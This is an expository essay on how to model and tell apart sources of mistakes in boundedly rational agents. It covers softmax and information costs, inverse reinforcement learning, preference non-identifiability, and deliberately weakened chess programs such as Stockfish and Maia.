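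*Probabilistic Choice as a Result of Mistakes*, an earlier version by Mattsson and Weibull (2000), points out that the number of options affects the agent's achieved utility differently than in random utility models. Under random utility with β = 1, an agent choosing among 100 identical routes worth 10 each expects its favourite to seem worth about 4.6 more than a single route would, because it picks the highest of 100 random draws. With a control cost and a uniform default, having 100 such routes is worth 10, the same as having one.

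These accounts can give identical choice probabilities but imply different remedies for mistakes. If the agent errs because learning the values takes effort, telling it the true values will remove its mistakes. If it errs because controlling its choices takes effort, it already knows the values and will keep making the same mistakes. If it errs because its deliberation is interrupted, it needs more time.

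The softmax formula also depends on how one measures information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020) prove in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* that, for a given prior, other information costs can produce the choice probabilities of any random utility model that adds noise to the values. We therefore can't tell whether information is costly by checking whether choices follow the softmax formula.

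### Does β measure resources?

Ortega and colleagues derive the logarithm in their cost from three conditions on a search for a target. The cost must depend continuously on the probability p that a random draw hits the target, it must be higher for less probable targets, and the costs of successive stages must add up. By the third condition, finding one street among 1,000 should cost as much as finding its district among 10 and then the street among the 100 in that district. Only a multiple of −log p meets all three conditions.

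A random search for one street among 1,000 takes 1,000 draws on average, while its cost by this formula is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. For a million streets, the cost doubles to 13.8 nats, but the search takes a thousand times as many draws. The logarithm better measures the work of an agent that has a sorted list and can discard half of it with each comparison. That takes about 10 comparisons for 1,000 streets and 20 for a million. Gottwald and Braun suggest that divergence may be the part of the cost that no better search method can eliminate, although they leave open exactly when this holds. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how information costs relate to computing time or memory.

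The softmax agent's random errors are optimal when the cost of deliberation is a divergence, but not when it is proportional to the number of routes the agent evaluates. In the new towns, each evaluation costs 0.5. Rejection sampling with β = 1 then has a net value of 9.72 − 1.09 = 8.63, while the satisficer that searches until it finds the route worth 10 has a net value of 9 and never takes a worse route.

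β can still rank agents by their resources even if it does not measure computing time. Gottwald and Braun define an elementary computation, for a uniform default, as a shift of probability from a less likely option to a more likely one. They count as a cost function anything that rises with every such shift, and extend the definition to other defaults. They prove that for an agent that maximises free energy, a higher β means a higher cost by every such function. This doesn't tell us how much higher the cost is, and some real costs fall outside the definition. A program that looks up a stored answer takes the same time whether the answer is definite or not.

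Ortega and colleagues also assume that one number can summarise all the limits on an agent's deliberation. A driver who has all evening to choose a district but only seconds to choose a street within it would seem to need two. Gottwald and Braun allow a separate β for each stage of such a decision. *Inattention to States and Characteristics* (2025) adds a second number in another way, with one cost for learning about the situation and another for departing from a fixed default. The resulting choice probabilities are proportional to

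Q(x)^w × P₀(x)^(1−w) × exp(β × U(x))

where w is the relative importance of the second cost. When w is 0 this is Matějka and McKay's formula, and when w is 1 it is the softmax with a fixed default.

### Puzzles under time pressure

In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) tested the free energy model by giving puzzles to 30 people recruited online. Each puzzle showed a ring of six patches of black and white circles. The participant had to set three circles in the centre to black or white so that they matched every patch in at least one place. Only one of the eight possible answers was correct.

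Participants first did 90 practice trials of 10 seconds each, using four puzzles. They then did 285 test trials, which lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds. One test trial in every 19 used a fifth puzzle that they had not practised. Participants could change their answer until time ran out, and a signal appeared one second before the end. They did not otherwise know how long a trial would be, so they couldn't plan their thinking to fit the time available. The theory of interruption requires that such planning be impossible.

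For each participant, Ortega and Stocker estimated a default from the overall frequency of each answer, a β for each duration and a set of utilities for each puzzle. The average divergence between the observed and predicted choices was 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits when they removed the default and used ordinary softmax. As time got shorter, people fell back on familiar answers, especially the solution that had been correct most often, rather than moving towards choosing all eight answers equally often.

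The close fit is less impressive than it sounds, because the model has many adjustable parameters. The researchers inferred the utilities from the participants' choices instead of setting them with rewards. With eight possible answers to each of five puzzles at three durations, there are 105 independent frequencies per participant, and the model fits them with 37 adjustable parameters in addition to the default. The researchers also derived the default from the same test trials, including those in which people had time to solve the puzzle. Answers given with almost no time to think would have been a more independent measure of habit.

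The comparison with ordinary softmax is better evidence. At any one duration, the two models can fit equally well, because ordinary softmax can reproduce the default's effect with suitable utilities. They make different predictions about how choices change when β changes and the utilities stay the same. The results favour the model with a default, and they suggest that within this task a single number captures most of the effect of time.

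β rose with the time allowed, but roughly in line with its logarithm, so each doubling of the time added about the same amount. In the simulation with a million policies, by contrast, the number of proposals grew roughly in proportion to β, so doubling the search effort would roughly double β. A researcher who knows a person's β in one task therefore can't convert it into seconds without measuring how the two are related in that task.

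The unpractised puzzle was the most common one with black and white reversed, but participants did not learn to solve it. Their estimated utilities for its answers were nearly equal. Practice seems to have taught them to recognise particular puzzles, so their β may describe how quickly they could recall an answer more than how quickly they could work one out.

### Who is optimising?

Ortega and Stocker say only that people act as if they were balancing utility against information. An agent could act this way without aiming to. The rejection sampler, for example, never computes a divergence, yet its choices maximise free energy exactly.

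The formula can also arise from an observer's ignorance. In their 2020 paper, Gottwald and Braun trace the free energy of decision models to the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for forming beliefs from incomplete data. Suppose an observer knows that an agent averages 9.72 on the three routes but has not seen which ones it takes. The agent might take A on 953 of 1,000 trips and C on the other 47, or A on 730, B on 268 and C on 2. Both records average about 9.72. The trips in the first record can be ordered in about 10⁸¹ ways, and those in the second in about 10²⁵⁶. If every order is equally likely beforehand, the observer should consider the second record far more likely, and its proportions match softmax with β = 1. This is a sound guess about the agent's behaviour, but it doesn't show how the agent thinks or what its thinking costs.

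## Telling interrupted deliberation from noise in observed mistakes

An observer who knows only how often an agent takes each route can explain those frequencies in several ways. She can learn more by changing the agent's situation, because a change that removes mistakes caused by noise may not affect mistakes caused by stopping early.

### Predictions for the three routes

Two agents choose among routes A, B and C, which are worth 10, 9 and 4. One has plenty of time but chooses by softmax with β = 1, so it takes A on 73% of its trips and B on almost all the others. The other chooses without noise, but it examines the routes in the order C, B, A and has to leave after examining two, so it always takes B. The table shows how often each agent fails to take A when an experimenter makes one change.

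| Change | Softmax agent | Stopped agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 100% |
| Multiply every value by ten | 0.005% | 100% |
| Let the agent examine A first | 27% | 0% |
| Allow time for a third evaluation | 27% | 0% |
| Go by the majority of 11 choices | 5% | 100% |

If every value really becomes ten times as large, for example because each trip pays ten times as much, the softmax agent will almost never make the mistake. Merely changing the unit has no such effect. The stopped agent would still take B however much A was worth, because it never learns A's value.

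If the stopped agent examines A first, it compares A with one other route and takes A. The order doesn't affect the softmax agent. A majority vote over eleven trips helps the softmax agent, because its mistakes vary from trip to trip, but not the stopped agent, which makes the same mistake every time.

Raising the stakes distinguishes interrupted deliberation from noise only if something outside the agent makes it stop. Suppose instead that the agent decides when to stop, that each evaluation reduces its payoff by 0.5, and that after examining C and B it expects a third evaluation to add 0.3. At the ordinary stakes, it stops and takes B. At ten times the stakes, the expected gain is 3, so it examines A and takes it. Higher stakes therefore correct this agent's mistake, just as they correct the softmax agent's.

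The extra-time test has a similar weakness, because it relies on β staying the same however long the agent thinks. In Ortega and Stocker's puzzles, people's β rose with the time allowed. Extra time would help these people whether they stop early or choose by softmax, so changing the search order is a better test for them.

### Stopped agents that look noisy

The two agents in the table are easy to tell apart because the stopped agent always stops at the same point in the same search. If its time varied instead, so that it examined three routes on 73% of its trips, two on 26.8% and one on 0.2%, it would take A, B and C as often as the softmax agent does. An observer could not then tell the two apart from these trips alone, however many she recorded. Multiplying the values by ten would still distinguish them, because the stopped agent would still take B on more than a quarter of its trips,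 while the softmax agent would almost never take it.

A random search order has a similar effect. An agent that evaluates two randomly chosen routes takes A two times in three and B otherwise, and a majority vote over 11 of its choices picks A 88% of the time. Noise can also produce repeated mistakes. If an agent misjudges A once and remembers the wrong figure, it will take B on every later trip, and voting won't correct the mistake. A majority vote therefore separates varying mistakes from recurring ones, like the split between variance and bias in the tests of language models, but it doesn't show whether noise or interrupted deliberation caused them.

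### Inferring a hidden budget

Researchers often have only a record of past behaviour and can't run experiments on the agent. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, proposed a method for such records. They assume that before each move the agent draws an inference budget b at random, runs a search algorithm for b steps and acts on the result. The probability that it takes action x is then

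P(x) = Σ P(b) × P(x | b)

where b runs over the possible budgets. The method looks for the distribution of budgets that makes the recorded actions most probable. If the agent's values are also unknown, the method can estimate them at the same time.

Suppose an observer knows that an agent examines the routes in the order C, B, A, and sees it take A on 14 of 20 trips, B on 5 and C on 1. Each budget leads to a different route, so her best estimate is that the agent examines three routes on 70% of trips, two on 25% and one on 5%. If the agent had examined A first, it would have taken A with any budget, and she could have learned nothing from the 20 trips about how long it thought.

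The method requires computing what the agent would do with every possible budget. If the agent uses an anytime algorithm, one run is enough, because a search of 20 steps produces the answers for all the smaller budgets along the way. With an algorithm that needs to know its budget in advance, the observer would need a separate run for each budget, or 1 + 2 + ... + 20 = 210 steps in total.

Jacob and colleagues use an agent in a maze to illustrate what a softmax model misses. The agent prefers an orange star to a blue one, and goes to the orange star when both are easy to find. When the path to the orange star is harder to find, though not longer, the agent goes to the blue star instead. In a softmax model the choice depends only on what each star is worth once the agent gets there, so the model predicts the same choice in both mazes.

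To test the method, they simulated agents that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead in mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' moves in new positions. A softmax model predicted 20%, and a model in which every agent looked 20 moves ahead predicted 16%. The budget model also recovered the five budgets almost exactly, while the fitted β was about the same for all five agents.

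The budget model had an advantage here because Jacob and colleagues generated the moves with the same truncated search that the model assumes. They presented the mazes as a check under ideal conditions. The result is good evidence that softmax noise is a poor substitute for a search limit when agents have one, but it is not evidence that people do. The simulated agents' choices also included some noise, because after each search they used softmax to choose a move from the values they had found.

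### Human players

The evidence from people is weaker. In one of the two human tests, a speaker and a listener saw three patches of colour, and the speaker had to describe one of them so that the listener would pick it. If two of the patches are purple, the word "purple" is ambiguous, and a speaker who thinks about how the listener will take it may call the bluer one "blue". The budget is the number of steps of such reasoning. Jacob and colleagues fitted their model to 46,994 rounds of the game between human players.

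When players were grouped by skill, the budget model identified the speaker's target 84.0% of the time, compared with 83.9% for a softmax model. When rounds were grouped by difficulty, the figures were 82.7% for the budget model and 83.5% for the softmax model. In predicting which patch the listener would pick, the budget model was also ahead for skill, by 0.8 percentage points, and behind for difficulty, by 0.6. A model with no reasoning about the other player already identified 83.3% of the targets, which left little room to detect either kind of limit.

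The fitted budgets were easier to interpret than the fitted noise parameter, β. The weakest players appeared to always use words literally, while stronger players sometimes considered how the listener would understand their words. There was no such clear pattern in β.

The other test used online chess games. A neural network trained on about six million moves predicted players' moves with 42.06% accuracy without any search. Jacob and colleagues then added Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Searching 100 positions for every player raised accuracy to 43.64%, and using a separate distribution of search budgets for each group of players with similar ratings raised it to 44.17%.

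They compared this last figure with 43.77% for a model that kept the amount of search fixed and instead fitted a search-exploration parameter, which controls how far the search follows the network's first guess rather than the search's own results. The difference of 0.4 percentage points is about 48 of the 12,040 test moves. The comparison also does not test interruption against softmax noise, because the rival parameter changes how the search works, not how randomly the player chooses afterwards.

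The fitted budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, as one would expect if they measured deliberation. But the model uses the same evaluation of positions for every player, and strong players probably judge positions better as well as searching further. Their larger budgets may therefore partly reflect better judgment.

### Foresight on the road

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test with 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot and 47 who overtook cars on a simulated highway. The test used inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring from people's actions what rewards they are pursuing. The standard version assumes that people add up rewards over the whole future and then choose by softmax.

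Kim and colleagues replaced this single planner with four that pursue the same reward but count it explicitly over different numbers of steps. Another component weights each planner according to the situation. The table shows how often each model's top prediction matched what people did in episodes held out from fitting.

| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Full foresight with softmax choice | 54.9% | 62.9% |
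| One limited depth for everybody | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth constant within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Models with limited foresight predicted people's actions better than the one with full foresight, and letting planning depth vary within an episode improved predictions further. Extra parameters do not explain this further improvement, because the model that keeps depth constant within each episode uses the same four planners and has as many parameters. Direct imitation, which copies people's actions without modeling what they want, predicted best, so people also did things that none of the planners predicted.

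The fitted depth is only an indirect measure of how far people looked ahead. Each planner also has a learned estimate of what will happen after its last step, so it does not ignore the distant future as a truncated search might. Kim and colleagues suggested testing the measure by putting people under time pressure, which should reduce the fitted depth if that depth reflects foresight. They found that more anxious people varied their depth less, with a correlation of −0.30, but the correlation was weaker and no longer statistically significant after they controlled for task scores.

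Some mistakes are specification errors, like that of the agent with the out-of-date map, and come from neither noise nor a short search. For example, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates a driver that tends to overlook ice. The driver plans the best route given the ice it notices, then slips on ice it missed.

Banerjee and colleagues recorded 100 trips by this driver and fitted an ordinary model of a driver that notices everything. The model could include softmax noise, occasional random actions, a discount on later rewards and a bonus for driving over ice. The best fit was noisier than the driver and sometimes failed to reach the destination. The driver crossed two patches of ice about equally often, but the fitted model crossed the first and mostly avoided the second. A researcher who considered only noise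 and preferences would therefore have misdescribed the driver, which was making a consistent mistake.

The researchers chose this road to show that such failures can happen, and no people took part. In further simulations, they could recover a driver's biases from its behaviour when they knew the correct form of the model, but some biases were harder to recover than others. For example, a driver biased towards overlooking parked cars usually notices them anyway because hitting one carries such a large penalty, so its driving shows little sign of the bias.

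### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

Observers often care more about what an agent was trying to do than about why it erred. People are good at inferring goals from failures, and even 18-month-olds will offer help to an adult whose plan has gone wrong. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a program built to make similar inferences.

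The program models an agent that plans a little way ahead, carries out that plan and then plans again. Each time, the agent has a random limit on how many situations it can consider, and it usually explores the most promising ones first. The program keeps a large collection of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan. It extends a guess only when the guessed plan runs out, and it drops guesses that don't match the agent's actions. The program therefore doesn't have to work out the best route to every possible goal in advance.

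*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) extended this model to cover mistakes at three levels. An agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, like someone who wants to spell "pear" with lettered blocks but stacks "paer". It may have the right goal but plan too few steps ahead, and put a block on top of one it will need later. Or it may have the right plan but drop a block in the wrong place, which the model treats as a tremble.

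The size of a detour can help an observer tell interrupted deliberation from noise. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that if a man takes one step out of his house and turns back for his keys, an observer might think he took a step too many. If he gets as far as the bus stop before turning back, he more likely failed to plan.

### The locked gem

One of their puzzles shows how much the explanation of a mistake can matter. An agent moves through a maze to collect a red, yellow or blue gem. Locked doors block some of the paths, and each key works only once. The agent walks to the first of two doors in front of the red gem and unlocks it with its only key. It then gets stuck at the second door, because the two other keys it should have collected first are now out of reach.

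As soon as the agent unlocked the first door, people watching recognised that it wanted the red gem, although they knew it would never get there. The model that allowed for short-sighted plans matched their judgement. A softmax model lowered the red gem's probability and favoured the yellow one, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that the agent seems equally likely at first to want the red gem or the yellow one. A short-sighted agent might unlock the door half the time if it wanted red and 5% of the time if it wanted yellow. Seeing it unlock the door raises the probability that it wants red to 0.5 / 0.55 = 91%. But a softmax agent has worked out the consequences of every action, so it knows that using the key here will put the red gem out of reach. If it wanted red, it might unlock the door only 1% of the time. With the figure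 for yellow still at 5%, seeing the door unlocked lowers the probability of red to 0.01 / 0.06 = 17%.

Alanqary and colleagues compared their models with human judgments in two experiments. In the first, they analysed the answers of 18 people who watched 16 trips through mazes like this one. People's average judgments had a correlation of 0.87 with those of the full model, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models that allowed for noisy actions but not for poor planning matched people slightly better than the full model when an agent only took a few false steps and then corrected itself, but they did much worse when the agent had planned badly.

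In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent build words from blocks, and the correlation was 0.86. After the agent stacked "paer", people remained confident that it meant "pear", but the softmax model rated "reap" as more likely because it takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The softmax model's inferences still matched people's well for planning mistakes, probably because the agent had to undo only one or two moves to correct them, which made them look like slips of the hand.

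The earlier pilot study by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had only eight participants but found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.89 for the model with limited planning and 0.51 for a softmax model. In one trip, an agent turned back for a key it had passed. The softmax model continued to favour the wrong gem because it assumes noisy actions, and an agent with noisy actions often undoes its own moves for no reason.

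In both studies, the researchers designed the trips to contain particular mistakes. The correlations therefore measure how well the models reproduce people's interpretations of mistakes, not how often real mistakes come from short plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their program on trips by five people who played the puzzles. Three-quarters of the way through a trip, the program ranked the player's true goal first 79% of the time in the mazes and 73% of the time with the blocks.

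### How the wrong account of error leads to the wrong goal

The stopped agent choosing between routes can mislead an observer in the same way. B is worth 1 less than A, but suppose the observer does not know what either route is worth and sees the agent take B on all 100 trips. If she assumes that it chooses by softmax with β = 1, she will conclude that B is worth at least 3.5 more than A, since with a smaller gap the agent would very probably have taken A at least once. After 1,000 such trips she will put the gap at 5.8 or more, and further trips will make her more confident that B is better.

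An observer who knew that the agent always stops after examining C and B would conclude only that B is better than C. An assistant that relied on the softmax estimate might hide route A to save the agent trouble, while one that knew about the early stop would point out A to the agent.

Softmax is still a safer assumption than perfect optimality. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds, through mathematical analysis, that the softmax model tolerates many kinds of error in the observer's model of how an agent chooses, while the assumption of optimality tolerates none. For example, an agent that trembles might take A on 80% of its trips and B and C on 10% each. Those trips can all be optimal only if the three routes are equally good. A softmax observer with β = 1 correctly infers that A is best, but she overestimates its lead over B at 2.1 and wrongly concludes that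 B and C are equal.

### Inferring goals and irrationality together

The observers in these examples all knew something about either the agent's values or its way of choosing. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer if she knows neither. They described an agent by a reward function R, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The observer sees the behaviour p(R) and tries to recover R and p. To make her task as easy as possible, they assumed that she knows what the agent would do in every situation.

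Even then, any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner will produce that behaviour from that reward function. The simplest such planner ignores the rewards and always produces the observed behaviour. The table gives five explanations of an agent that always takes route B.

| Planner | Values of A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Examine C and B, take the better | 10, 9, 4 |
| Examine all three, take the best | 0, 1, 0 |
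| Examine all three, take the worst | 0, −1, 0 |
| Examine C and B, take the worse | −10, −9, −4 |
| Take B without examining anything | Any values |

A helper who believed the explanation in the top row would send the agent along A, while one who believed that the agent takes the worse of C and B would send it along C. Armstrong and Mindermann also applied an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the helper does, at least one reward function compatible with the behaviour makes the helper's shortfall half as large as the worst possible one.

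Scientists often choose among theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argued that choosing the simplest does not solve the problem. An explanation consists of a planner and a reward function, and a program that contains both needs only a few more lines to generate the agent's behaviour. No explanation can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. But adding a few lines that reward whatever the agent does turns that program into an explanation, so such empty explanations are among the simplest available.

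Simplicity also does not rule out an explanation that is the opposite of the true one. One can reverse the sign of every reward in the true explanation and have the planner seek low rewards instead of high ones. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. The explanation that an agent tries to reach its goals and sometimes fails is therefore about as simple as the explanation that it tries to avoid them and does so very badly.

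### Ways round the result

Part of Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is an unproven conjecture that the explanations people find reasonable are much more complex than the empty ones. They pointed out that a full account of human irrationality would have to specify the size of every bias in every situation, and that views of what is rational differ between cultures and even within one person over time. If the conjecture is false, the true explanation might be about as simple as the empty ones, but the version with reversed signs would remain.

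The length of a program also depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single character and all the others are very long, but one would have to know the true explanation already. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledged that length depends on the language, and limited their claims to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as reversing a sign or picking the largest of several numbers.

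A more practical objection is that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, as the participants who watched the locked gem did. Armstrong and Mindermann replied that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. They hoped that a few of these "normative assumptions" would be enough to infer the rest from data. Alanqary and colleagues made several such assumptions when they limited the agent to three gems and assumed it was trying to get one.

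The route experiments also need assumptions about what the agent wants. If the experimenter knows that the agent wants the most valuable route, she can show that it stops too early by having it examine A first. If she doesn't know what it wants, she can't rule out that it prefers A when A comes first and B when A comes last.

One could derive the assumptions from evolution by supposing that human planning makes the best use of a limited brain in the environment where people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this would be extremely difficult in practice, and objected that human goals differ from what evolution selected for. One could also learn the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers who tried this in 2019, learning the planner and the rewards in separate steps, concluded that it involves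 significant practical challenges.

The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to help the agent in ways it could not help itself, because they have to decide which of its actions were mistakes. It does no harm if the goal is only to predict behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the two researchers, notes that if two theories make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, and either can be used for prediction.

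How much the choice of planner matters depends on how different the plausible planners are. Kim and colleagues compared the rewards they inferred assuming full foresight with those they inferred assuming limited foresight. The correlation between the two, calculated for each participant, averaged about 0.75 for crossing the road and 0.86 for overtaking. Repeating the analysis with the same planner gave correlations of about 0.80 to 0.88, so changing the planner altered the inferred rewards only slightly more than rerunning the same method did. But both planners model people as seeking high rewards, so their agreement is no evidence against an explanation in which people seek low ones.

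## Artificial agents made imperfect on purpose

A designer who builds mistakes into a program knows where they come from, while an observer of people has to guess whether a mistake came from noise, a short search or something else. The designer still needs to find out whether the program's mistakes resemble the ones people make.

One reason to want a fallible agent is to give people an opponent they can beat. McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, note that chess programs became less fun and less instructive to play as they got stronger. Another reason is to simulate people, so that an economist can test an auction before running it with real bidders. Real bidders sometimes overpay, so simulated bidders who never did would predict their behavior poorly. A third reason is to help a machine that interacts with people plan for their mistakes.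 A self-driving car, for example, needs the fallible agent only as a model of human drivers and doesn't have to make mistakes itself.

### Noise that gathers information

Programs that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) also take random actions, but to find better options. Suppose an agent knows nothing about the three routes, tries B first and gets 9. If it always repeats the best route it has tried, it will never try A. Under a common rule called epsilon-greedy, it picks a route at random with a small probability ε. With ε at 0.1, it has a 1 in 30 chance of picking A on each trip, so it takes about 30 trips on average to first try A.

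The formula is the same as for a tremble, but these random trips need not be decision errors. If the agent's objective covers all its future trips, finding a better route can be worth a few bad trips. Once the agent knows all three values, the same noise loses it 0.23 per trip with no benefit, so designers usually reduce ε as the agent learns, whereas they have to keep the noise in a deliberately weak opponent.

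### How Stockfish plays badly

Stockfish is a free chess program that is far stronger than any human. It scores positions in pawns, so a score of 1 means an advantage of about one pawn. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, users can weaken it with the Skill Level setting, which runs from 0 to 20. Below 20, the program compares several candidate moves, normally its best four, and sometimes plays a weaker one.

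A forum post by amchess, in *Stockfish randomicity*, quotes the code that makes this choice. Stockfish adds a bonus to each candidate's score and plays the move with the highest total:

total = s + [w × (best − s) + δ × r] / 128

Here s is the move's score, best is the highest score, and w is 120 minus twice the Skill Level. For each move, the program draws r at random from the whole numbers between 0 and w − 1. The term δ is the gap in score between the best and worst candidates, capped at one pawn.

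The first part of the bonus makes up most of a weaker move's deficit. At level 0, a move that loses a pawn gets back 120/128 of it and ends up only a sixteenth of a pawn behind. The second part adds a random amount, up to almost a pawn. The table shows how often a weaker move would beat the best one if the program compared only those two, with δ at one pawn. A knight is worth about three pawns and a queen about nine.

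| Skill Level | Move 1 pawn worse | 3 pawns worse | 9 pawns worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 32% | 8% |
| 10 | 26% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 19 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As with softmax, large mistakes are rarer than small ones. But softmax gives every option some chance, whereas here a move that is too much worse than the best one is never chosen. At level 10, the limit is a gap of about 3.5 pawns.

Some of the resulting mistakes look odd. If an opponent captures a knight and there is only one way to recapture, even a beginner will usually see it, but at level 0 the program may well play something else. But in a position with four sound moves and one tempting blunder, the program will avoid the blunder unless its search misjudges the moves and includes the blunder among its four candidates.

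The Skill Level setting also cuts the search short. Stockfish picks the weakened move when the search depth reaches the Skill Level plus one, so at level 0 it uses scores from a search of depth 1. The setting therefore combines interrupted deliberation with decision noise, and a player who beats level 4 but loses to level 5 can't tell whether the deeper search or the smaller noise made the difference.

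Users can instead choose an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on results, between 1,320 and 3,190. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019) records the change that introduced this option. The program converts the rating into a fractional Skill Level. In a later version of the code, a rating of 2,255, halfway along the scale, corresponds to a level of about 5.3. The scale is based on games between chess programs, so a setting of 1,500 may not give an even game to a person rated 1,500.

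Stockfish still worked this way in July 2026. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) describes a fix to the same function, which could crash when the program used tablebases. The function relied on the moves being sorted by score, and with a tablebase they may not be.

### Limiting the search instead

A user can also leave the noise off and stop the search at a given depth, after a given number of positions (called nodes) or after a given time. In an example in Stockfish's documentation, the program had examined 174 positions by the end of depth 5 and 20,978 by the end of depth 10. A node limit therefore allows finer adjustments than a depth limit. It also keeps the amount of work roughly constant, whereas searching to a fixed depth takes more work in complicated positions.

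According to Stockfish's list of frequently asked questions, the program skips most moves that look unpromising and follows important ones, such as checks, past the nominal depth. At a depth of 5, it can therefore miss a short checkmate that a plain search of five half-moves would find. People also ignore most moves, but not necessarily the same ones.

A depth-limited program that runs on a single processor thread and stores nothing from earlier searches plays the same move every time it reaches a given position. A person who finds a winning line against it can therefore repeat the whole game. Adding noise prevents this, which is one practical reason to combine noise with a depth limit.

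The chess site Lichess combines limited search depth with noise in its computer opponents. A post on its forum lists the settings for all eight, which use a version of Stockfish that accepts negative Skill Levels. The first five search to depth 5 and differ only in Skill Level, from −9 to 7. The sixth and seventh search deeper with less noise, and the eighth searches to depth 22 with none.

### Do weakened programs play like people?

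McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested this by measuring how often programs chose the move a human had played. They took games from Lichess between players of similar strength and sorted them into nine groups by rating, from about 1100 to 1900, with about 500,000 positions in each. They left out the first ten half-moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds left.

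Stockfish, limited to depths from 1 to 15, matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Depth 1 did better than depth 5, and depth 15 did best. Every version predicted stronger players better than weaker ones, and the strongest version was usually the best predictor of even fairly weak players. This is evidence against the idea that limiting depth makes Stockfish play like a weak human, because shallow versions should then have predicted weak players better than strong ones.

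The researchers also tried Leela, a program that learns chess by playing against itself. They weakened it by using copies saved earlier in its training. Accuracy at predicting players' moves ranged from 26% for an early copy to 46% for a late one, but each copy predicted weak and strong players about equally well.

They then built Maia, which has the same kind of neural network as Leela but learns from human games to predict people's moves. They trained nine versions, one for each rating group, on 12 million games each. Each version's highest accuracy was about 51% to 53%, usually on players rated close to those it had learned from. No version fell below 46% on any of the nine groups. Maia also predicted people's large mistakes better than Leela did.

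Maia chooses chess moves without searching ahead. Adding a small tree search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Giving the network the previous six moves by each player raised accuracy by about 3 points.

The study is good evidence that limiting Stockfish's depth does not reproduce human mistakes, but it did not test Skill Level. Its measure would also penalise noise, even if the noise were perfectly human. Suppose that 70% of players in some position choose one move and 30% another. A program that always plays the first will match a player 70% of the time. One that plays the two moves in the human proportions will match only

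0.7² + 0.3² = 58%

of the time, although its play is more lifelike. For the same reason, a program that always plays the most common human move will avoid many individual mistakes, like the majority vote over eleven trips, and may be stronger than the people it learned from. A designer who wants human mistakes at human rates should draw moves from the network's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one.

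### Search held close to human play

Imitation has trouble with strong players, who calculate long sequences that a network may not reproduce at a glance. Unrestricted search has the opposite problem, since it finds strong moves that people would not consider. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, combined the two. Their program searches for good moves but loses value for departing from a policy that it learned from human games. If H(x) is the probability that the human policy gives to move x, and U(x) is the value that the search finds, the best compromise is

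P(x) ∝ H(x) × exp(β × U(x))

This is the solution of the free energy functional with human habits as the default. The divergence, which earlier represented the effort of deliberation, here represents the designer's wish for human-like play.

Suppose people take route A on 30% of their trips, B on 60% and C on 10%. At β = 0, the program copies these proportions. Once β exceeds 0.69, A becomes its most likely choice. At β = 1, it takes A 58% of the time, B 42% and C almost never. It then makes fewer mistakes than people do, but still takes B more often than ordinary softmax would (27%).

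In chess and Go, this kind of search predicted human moves more accurately than imitation alone and also played better. In the board game Diplomacy, a related method matched the accuracy of imitation and played much better. The effect of search on accuracy depends on how closely the search follows the human policy, so these results need not contradict the finding that search made Maia less accurate. The later study of inferred budgets in chess also found a small gain from searching 100 positions.

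The method combines both devices, a limited search budget and a random final choice. Most of its errors are common human ones that the search either missed or did not score low enough to outweigh habit.

Later work still trains on human games. *Maia-2* (2024) replaces the nine networks with one that covers all skill levels. The predictions of separately trained networks may not change smoothly from one rating to the next, so the researchers measured the consistency of the new model's predictions across levels as well as their accuracy. They also tested the model on games between players of different strengths.

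*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, which learns from human games which moves to play, when to think for a long time and when to resign. To make the comparison with Maia fair, the researchers used whichever Maia model was closest to the players' rating, so Maia-1500 predicted moves in a game rated 1480. They had no baseline for thinking time or resignation because they knew of no other program that modelled either.

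### Temperature in language models

Language models have a built-in source of noise, because they choose each token by softmax on its score z:

P(token) ∝ exp(z / t)

where t is the sampling temperature. At a temperature near 0, the model almost always writes the token with the highest score.

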